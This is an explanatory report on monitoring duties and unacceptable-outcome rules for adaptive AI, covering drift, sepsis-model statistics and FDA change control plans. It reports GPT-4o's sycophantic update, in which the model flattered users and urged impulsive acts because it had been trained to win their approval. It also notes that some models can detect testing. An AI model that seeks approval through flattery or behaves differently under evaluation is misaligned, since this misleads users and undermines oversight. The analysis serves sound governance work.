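# Laws that require monitoring of adaptive AI and define unacceptable outcomes

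## How AI systems change after release, and what a law can require

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour can change after release, because it learns from use or because somebody updates it. Chatbots, software that reads medical images, recruitment tools and trading programs can all be adaptive. Even a system that stays the same can perform worse when the people or equipment around it change. Lawmakers can address these changes mainly by requiring someone to monitor a system after release and by specifying outcomes that must not occur.

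A well-documented example is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that the US company OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts that OpenAI published, blames an excessive focus on short-term feedback and says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

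The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the mechanics. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

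Before the release, OpenAI used sets of test questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI explicitly discouraged it in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

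Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it. Those users were also more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this fault because it measured user approval, which training had already pushed the model to seek.

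Users complained about the fault at once, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff had seen enough in the early usage and feedback to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. This only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic.

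### How a system's behaviour changes

OpenAI was here what the EU AI Act calls a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers and deployers can both change how a system behaves. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys software to read scans.

The most literal kind of adaptation is learning from use. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of small devices that learn on the spot, gives the example of a brain-machine interface that learns new motor commands from a person's brain signals while retaining the old ones. Nobody issues a new version when such a device changes, so a regulator has no release at which to ask for a new test. User ratings also shaped GPT-4o, but through a training run that ended in a decision to release. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario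 and Hatherley, 2026) adds that two copies of what looks like the same system may behave differently at two sites because the local data or update schedules differ.

Periodic retraining is more common in ordinary products. The provider trains the model again on newer data, either on a schedule or in response to a trigger. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists falling performance, detected drift and changes in upstream data among the triggers. It also notes that there is no sharp line between frequent, small retraining and continual learning. Retraining does not always improve a system on every kind of case. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that traced blood vessels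 well in scans of healthy eyes but poorly in eyes with macular degeneration. Retraining it on diseased eyes raised the question of how to keep it from losing its skill on healthy ones, a failure that engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

A provider can also replace the underlying model. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. The product kept its name, but the new model validated users less and pushed back more on delusional thinking. Some users complained that they had lost a friend. When a company builds its service on another firm's model, that firm can change the service in the same way.

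The amount of work behind an update is a poor guide to its effect. Developers can change a system's instructions or filters without retraining the model, as in the Sunday-night repair to ChatGPT's system prompt. Filters that block certain answers sit outside the model, so Afdideh and colleagues leave them out of their survey of 48 techniques, though they accept that regulators may care about them. They also mention ways to edit single facts in a model, or to steer its internal signals, that can change behaviour substantially with almost no computing.

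Users learn over time when to trust a system, but that knowledge becomes outdated when the system changes, and they may not notice the change. EU law requires a new assessment only for a "substantial modification", which is roughly any change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley observe that many changes below this threshold still affect how much people should rely on the output.

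### Drift

Drift alters a system's performance even if nobody has changed the system. Statisticians write X for the inputs and y for the correct answer or real outcome, also called the ground truth. Drift can occur in the inputs, P(X), in the frequency of outcomes, P(y), or in the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y|X).

Drift in inputs can change an AI system's results even when the model stays the same. In one breast-screening system, a software update to the X-ray equipment subtly changed the images, and the share of women the AI model marked for recall tripled. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and reports the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator hosted.

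The best figures on drift in the frequency of outcomes come from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses a risk score to estimate which veterans will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to more than five million veterans a year. The share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days of being scored fell from 3.8% in 2016 to 3.0% in 2020. Among the 10% with the highest scores, this share, known as the positive predictive value, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

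The score had not become worse at finding patients at risk, since in both years the high-risk tenth contained about 48% of all the veterans who went on to hospital or died. If a score flags 10% of a population and catches 48% of the cases, its positive predictive value is about 18% when 3.8% of people are cases (0.48 × 3.8 ÷ 10) and about 14% when 3.0% are. The lower frequency of cases therefore accounts for nearly the whole fall. Nineteen inputs had also shifted, but the decline persisted when the researchers rebuilt the score without the variables they suspected. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) states more generally that accuracy and precision depend on how common an outcome is, so an alarm tied to them can go off when the classifier has not changed. A law that sets a limit on one such figure has to account for changes in how common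 the outcome is.

The relation between inputs and outcomes changes when, for example, doctors revise the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing a disease. A patient whose reading falls between the old and new thresholds now has a different correct diagnosis, and a model that learned the old rule will get it wrong.

These differences affect what data a monitor has to collect. As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains, a monitor can detect a shift in inputs from the inputs alone, but it typically needs ground truth to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Ground truth is often expensive and slow to arrive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual substitutes in medicine, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of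 a 90-day outcome. Finding the cause of a change is harder still. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its warnings lead doctors to treat patients earlier, which may simultaneously change the patients' condition, the tests doctors order, and the link between symptoms and outcome.

### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

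A test evaluates one version of a system on one set of data, using measures that somebody chose. The measures used to test the April update missed its problem. A trial of Google's breast-screening AI showed the limits of testing on one set of data.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran the system on the past mammograms of 115,973 British women, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54% of the cancers that emerged over that period, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and raised only slightly more false alarms. This was a large and careful test by the standards of the field.

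In 2023 the team ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in London, without affecting patients' care. They had set its threshold for recalling a woman using data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to tell suspicious images from normal ones had not declined, but the threshold was out of date, and the researchers needed live data to discover this.

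Better tests would narrow the gap but can't close it, because some relevant changes, such as the next scanner upgrade or retraining, happen after the test. General-purpose models add another difficulty because some can detect that they are being tested, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency.

### Monitoring duties and unacceptable outcomes

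A monitoring duty is a legal obligation to collect and analyse evidence on how a released system behaves. To be useful, it must specify who has to monitor the system, what they must monitor and how often.

What a company monitors for affects which problems it can find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

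If a law requires just the provider or just the hospital to monitor an AI system, a fault that only their combined records would reveal can go unnoticed. The provider knows which version of the software is running, while the hospital knows that it has upgraded the scanner and holds patients' later diagnoses. Rotalinti and colleagues find that guidance on medical AI puts the main responsibility on the manufacturer, while regulators check that monitoring takes place and seldom do it themselves.

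The monitoring interval has to fit the speed of the change. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within five days of releasing it, so a yearly audit could have missed the episode. The veterans' score showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, but its performance declined during the pandemic. More frequent checks are not always better. In the London trial, fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, and the weekly figures varied so much that Kelly and colleagues found real drift hard to detect.

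An unacceptable outcome is a result that a law forbids, or one that triggers a ban, a report or a withdrawal when it occurs or is likely to occur. It may be a single event, such as a death, or a pattern that exists only across many decisions, such as a recruitment tool rejecting women more often than men. A rejected applicant cannot detect that pattern from one letter.

Monitoring and definitions of unacceptable outcomes are each weak without the other, and the GPT-4o episode showed both weaknesses. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but nobody measured it before release, so the breach went unnoticed until users complained. Expert testers were uneasy about the model, but there was no rule for how to act on their unease, and good ratings outweighed it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

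Rotalinti and colleagues propose to join the two tools through thresholds that a provider sets in advance. Drift past a warning threshold raises concern, and drift past an action threshold requires someone to intervene. The thresholds depend on the use. For example, a screening tool can tolerate more false alarms than a triage tool can tolerate missed cases. Ferrario and Hatherley argue for distinct steps over a sliding scale. In their toy example, a system stays in the top band while its accuracy varies above 0.9, and only a fall below that line counts as an event, so nobody has to react to each small fluctuation. In their view, the EU AI Act helps to identify which changes matter, and the engineers' monitoring tools track the changes as they happen.

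This approach is harder to apply to some harms, such as sycophancy, which has no natural unit. OpenAI said it would in future block releases based on indirect measures or testers' judgement when it lacked a good direct measure. A company can adopt such a rule for itself fairly easily, but it is harder for a legislature to do so because a provider facing a fine needs to know beforehand what counts as a breach.

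Lawmakers and regulators have combined monitoring requirements and definitions of unacceptable outcomes in different ways. The medical cases below are a hospital prediction model that deteriorated and the US system for approving changes to devices in advance. The EU cases are its monitoring duty for high-risk systems, a retrained recruitment tool, and the ban on non-consensual AI-made sexual images. The other cases cover hiring tools in New York City and Colorado, trading algorithms and bank models, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

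## Detecting deterioration in a hospital prediction model

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts the staff. A much-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems supplies with its electronic medical records. It recalculates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. Studies of this model show what a hospital must measure, and how many patients it must observe, to establish that a prediction model has got worse.

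### Version 1 and the pandemic

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. They measured the model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

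The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65.

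This gap does not show that the model deteriorated, because the model may never have reached 0.76 at Michigan under Michigan's definition. A hospital that used the developer's figure as its baseline could therefore have reported a decline that never happened. Required monitoring has to start with a baseline measured at the hospital itself.

Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led to spurious alerts. One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch off the model.

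Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Over six weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The study did not measure accuracy. Some of the increase may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Michigan acted three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained about the number of alerts.

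### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan, which had by then resumed using version 1. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the earlier figures. That threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a single national threshold would have worked badly. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

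Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, looked specifically for drift. They ran version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system and calculated its performance every week for about six months. They found no deterioration, but six months is a short time to look for drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

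### How many cases a test needs

Missing one more case in every 11 lowers sensitivity by about nine percentage points. Suppose a rule requires a hospital to detect a slightly larger fall, from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity is measured only in patients who actually have sepsis, so the hospital must work out how many of them it needs to observe.

With n cases, chance alone makes the measured sensitivity vary around its true value. The standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.400/√n when the true sensitivity p is 80% and 0.458/√n when it is 70%. The hospital then has to choose two error rates. It might accept a 5% risk of an alarm when nothing has changed, counting surprises in both directions, which puts the alarm line 1.96 standard deviations below 80%. It might also want an 80% chance of an alarm if sensitivity really has fallen to 70%, which means that the line must lie 0.84 standard deviations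 above 70%. These two margins have to fit into the gap of ten percentage points:

1.96 × 0.400/√n + 0.84 × 0.458/√n = 0.10

This gives √n ≈ 11.7, so n ≈ 137. The hospital would raise an alarm if the model detected 100 or fewer of 137 true cases.

If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to follow about 6,850 patients to find the 137 cases needed to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. If the fall affects only a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, such as one ethnic minority, the hospital needs 137 cases from that group and has to follow about 68,500 patients in all. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 528.

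The calculation also assumes that 80% is a fixed legal minimum. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* distinguishes testing against a fixed minimum from testing whether performance has fallen more than a tolerated amount below the system's own earlier level. The second test needs more data because the earlier performance is itself an estimate from a limited number of patients. With the same error rates and no tolerated fall, the hospital would need about 294 cases from before the change and another 294 from after it. Comparing the system with its own past can also miss a gradual decline if every update resets the baseline.

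*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate how long this takes in practice. The three hospitals near Boston had 1,049 sepsis cases in 11 weeks, so they would collect 137 in about ten days. Only 54 of the 1,049 cases were in patients under 34, so collecting 137 in that age group would take more than six months. The model caught 35% of those 54 cases, compared with 62% of all cases, but with so few patients, the true rate for the age group could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

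A small hospital may never have enough cases to test how well the model works for the groups that a law is most meant to protect. The provider could pool data from many hospitals, but if the model fails at only one of them, the pooled average may barely change.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

The more often a hospital tests the model, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If each monthly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the model never changes. If the hospital tests ten patient groups separately each month, it should expect six false alarms a year.

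The simplest remedy is to make each monthly test stricter by dividing the 5% by twelve. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but each test then needs about 235 cases instead of 137. Sequential tests are more efficient because they use all the data collected so far. The hospital sets a total risk of false alarm for the whole period and allocates part of it to each test. For many simultaneous tests, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

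Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, apply a similar idea. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the differences between expected and observed results. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a persistent fault makes the total climb until it crosses a limit. The chart can therefore detect a small, lasting decline that would not be clear from any single month's results.

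Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, combined the two methods in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. The limit on their CUSUM chart changes over time to keep the total risk of a false alarm at a chosen level, here 10%. On real data, the chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery. When the researchers kept retraining the model, it stayed calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks continued to match the observed frequencies.

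In simulations, the method's false-alarm rate exceeded 10% when the researchers had little baseline data. It reached 19% to 24% for one type of continually retrained model, even though the patients had not changed, because the retraining did not keep the model perfectly calibrated. Retraining also delayed alarms after a real change, because it partly corrected the model while evidence was still accumulating on the chart.

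Hospitals can check different things at different intervals. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that checks for technical failures every day and for changes in usage and data drift every week. Daily checks suit a broken data feed, which is apparent immediately, but a hospital can detect a fall in sensitivity only as cases accumulate.

### Late, missing and disputed ground truth

Testing sensitivity also requires establishing which patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% across the definitions. If a law required an AUROC of at least 0.90 but didn't specify the definition, the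 hospitals' choice of definition could determine whether they complied.

They could also choose whether to evaluate the model by hospital stay or by hour. Tuttle and colleagues first used only the highest score from each stay, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. This produced an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then tested, hour by hour, whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Measured this way, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

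A model can also look more accurate than it is when the evaluation includes predictions made after doctors already suspect the illness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that version 1, tested on 77,000 adults, had an AUROC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions. Version 2 does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

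Hospitals fail to record some cases of sepsis. The research definition, Sepsis-3, counts an infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient, that patient is not counted as a missed case, and the measured sensitivity is too high. Manual review of records can find some of these patients, but it is expensive. Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on cases where the model is least certain.

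Other outcomes are clear but take time to observe. If a model predicts death within 90 days, whoever monitors it must wait at least 90 days to fully check its predictions, so they can't fully measure a failure that begins in January until April.

In the meantime a hospital can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* simulated this for software that reads medical images. Its CUSUM charts compare how often the software reports a finding with its past rate for patients of similar age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Such charts don't need ground truth. They would have flagged the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, but could not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong.

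Not every known change in a hospital matters. Finlayson and colleagues list more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, as a change that can mislead a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift in the data when two hospitals adopted such a test, but it did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

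### When a correct alert looks false

The hardest problem arises when an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose that 100 patients will develop septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, unless they get extra treatment. The model raises alerts for 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat all 80 and prevent shock in 40. Of the 60 patients who still develop shock, the model had flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity falls to 67%. The model has not changed, but this drop is larger than the one in the calculation above, and a test on 137 cases would probably raise an alarm. If the model raised 400 alerts in total, the share that looks correct would also fall, from 20% to 10%, and a hospital that trusted these figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

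With Sepsis-3, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The patient may then meet the definition because of those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four health systems had stayed close to their historical levels.

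*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reviews the possible corrections. The most reliable is to withhold the model's output from randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This is in effect a permanent clinical trial, and becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts, because the patients without them may get worse care. It is also slow, because a hospital that withheld alerts from one patient in ten would again need 68,500 patients to find 137 cases among those without alerts, at 2% prevalence.

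Running the model silently avoids the problem, but only before doctors start to use it. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions this way, because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A hospital can instead monitor only the patients who did not get the extra treatment, since it has not altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues show that this gives valid results for calibration if doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if unrecorded facts bias the untreated group by a constant amount. The method does not work for AUROC without further adjustment. It also becomes less effective as doctors come to trust the model. If they treat nearly everyone the model rates as high-risk, few of those patients remain to be monitored. In the simulations, this substantially delayed the detection of changes that mainly affected high-risk patients.

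Tracking patients' health directly, for example through death rates, avoids the need to judge individual predictions. But death rates can fall because of the season or a new drug, and they can stay flat because doctors ignore an accurate model. Adding treatment as a variable in the prediction model may make the problem worse, because treated patients are often the sickest and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

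Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented and correcting the accuracy figures for them. In their simulations, when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, while the corrected sensitivity stayed close to the true value. The correction depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully verify that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't work for the Epic model as normally used.

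If the model influences doctors only through its alerts, the distortion does not affect the negative predictive value, which is the share of patients without an alert who stay well. However, this value is not very informative when the illness is rare. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues it was 98.5%, but a model that never raised an alert would have scored 96.7%.

### Proposals for numerical limits

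Some researchers want to set fixed limits for monitoring results. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews. Under this plan, the hospital must validate the model again if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the outcome shifts by more than 10%. Such limits are easy to read and enforce, but they don't adjust for sample size. If the 10% is a relative change and a hospital expects 137 cases a quarter, chance alone would move the count by more than 10% in about 25% of quarters.

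*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) borrows measures from finance and decision theory and proposes two limits. One is on calibration error, the average gap between predicted and true risk. The other is on the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, called conditional value-at-risk in finance. In a simulated year of use, the model's AUROC stayed near 0.83 while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and its conditional value-at-risk rose from 0.08 to 0.28. Both measures passed their limits by month six, and monitoring AUROC alone would not have detected the deterioration. However, the limits come from this invented example, and Chakraborty offers no evidence about what level of harm patients or regulators should accept.

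Chakraborty would also limit cumulative regret, the total difference between the results of the decisions made and the results of the best decisions in hindsight. This captures harm that builds up through many small delays, such as repeated advice to postpone cancer treatment. To calculate it, a hospital would need to know what would have happened to each patient under a different decision. A successful sepsis alert looks false because the same information is missing.

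*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends preset thresholds like those Rotalinti and colleagues propose, and suspending the system when safety is at risk. It allows retraining only after someone has investigated the cause. Michigan's experience in 2020 supports being able to suspend a system before that investigation is complete, since the hospital had to decide about the alerts within weeks, before it knew how many were wrong.

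## Medical devices in the United States: approving changes in advance

When a model deteriorates, developers usually retrain it. If the model is part of a medical device sold in the United States, the device's maker may first need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since the end of 2022, federal law has let makers obtain that permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each change must pass.

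### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The FDA authorises devices by three main routes. It approves the riskiest devices individually. It clears devices that are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which is called the predicate. It uses the De Novo route for lower-risk devices that have no predicate. Each time, it judges a particular version of a product. The maker of a cleared device generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For an approved device, the rule covers any change that affects either.

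Changing a drug or a physical device is often difficult, but changing software is fast and easy. Even so, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) explain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the FDA had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly identified 89% of scans without one. Its maker might improve these figures by training the model on more scans or adding data from patients' health records, but under the old rules a significant change would need a new review.

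A locked algorithm's performance can still change, as it did with the sepsis alerts in 2020. But unrestricted updates have risks too. Feng and colleagues note that companies have changed medical products to extend a patent or to change what competitors have to match. A well-meaning company can also make a product worse, for example by switching to a simpler model that uses fewer measurements.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing a plan for future changes together with the device. Congress wrote this idea into law on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get an inadequate device authorised by promising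 to improve it. Section 515C applies to medical devices generally, with or without AI.

The FDA then explained what it expects from plans for AI devices, first in an April 2023 draft and then in a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe this version as having the same three-part plan, the same main limits and six worked examples.

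### What a plan contains

The plan begins by describing the modifications. The FDA recommends that it list a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason and a performance target. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether all copies will change in the same way.

The modification protocol comes next and covers data, retraining, testing and release. For data, the maker explains how it will collect new cases, establish the ground truth and keep the test cases away from the developers. The FDA also asks how the maker will prevent developers from gradually learning about test cases that are used repeatedly, because later versions may then score well without being any better for patients. For retraining, the maker states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as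 a certain amount of new data or observed drift.

The testing part sets out the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. It also asks how the maker will check high-risk groups of patients and keep a gain in sensitivity from lowering specificity too much. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the device correctly clears. The part on release covers how users will learn about the update and how the maker will monitor it, and may include criteria for restoring the previous version.

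The plan ends with an impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the modified device with the unmodified one. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The GPT-4o update showed why the combined effect matters.

An authorised plan becomes part of the device. The maker records each update made under the plan in its own files and does not have to apply to the FDA. If the maker later applies for a different change, the FDA wants a summary of those updates but does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA therefore has to catch most weaknesses when it reviews the plan, before the updates exist. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

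### Unsuitable, automatic and local changes

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also generally wants a device to keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because it is hard to judge beforehand whether the device would be safe for other conditions or patients. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) notes that the draft guidance clearly excluded changes to the indications, while the final version may allow a few, such as use with an additional device.

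The FDA illustrates these limits with software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. Under its plan, the maker may extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum standard. The maker needs a new application to use heat-sensing cameras, which the plan did not mention, or to offer a version directly to patients, which would create risks that the plan does not address.

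The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which software makes without human review, and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on guiding principles, presents the plans as a way to benefit from continuous learning. King & Spalding, a law firm that advises device makers, is less optimistic. The FDA still expects the maker to verify and validate the entire device after each modification, which is hard for a device that changes continually. The firm thinks a maker would probably have to automate these checks and perhaps build them into the device's operating environment. Plans are therefore much better suited to periodic retraining than to devices that learn from every patient.

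A plan may also allow different changes at different hospitals if it states which local conditions justify them. In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. The labelling should describe the version in use at each site, which helps with Ferrario and Hatherley's problem of two copies that look the same but behave differently. However, local versions make monitoring harder because there are fewer patients to collect evidence from for each version.

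If a new version fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not release the version. The final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*. If the maker investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to specific aspects of the plan, it may test again. Retesting is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong file, but every repeated test gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck.

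### One device, two updates

The FDA's first example is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To release a new version, the maker has to show that it produces significantly fewer false alarms and that its sensitivity is no more than a stated margin below the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but a real plan should normally state them.

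In the permitted case, the maker collects data, then retrains and tests the model, following the plan. False alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

In the other case, the maker again follows the protocol for retraining. The new model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, even though the model appears to have improved, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state. An alarm that sounds before anything is visibly wrong also raises new questions, such as how long staff should wait before treating it as false.

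### How small losses add up

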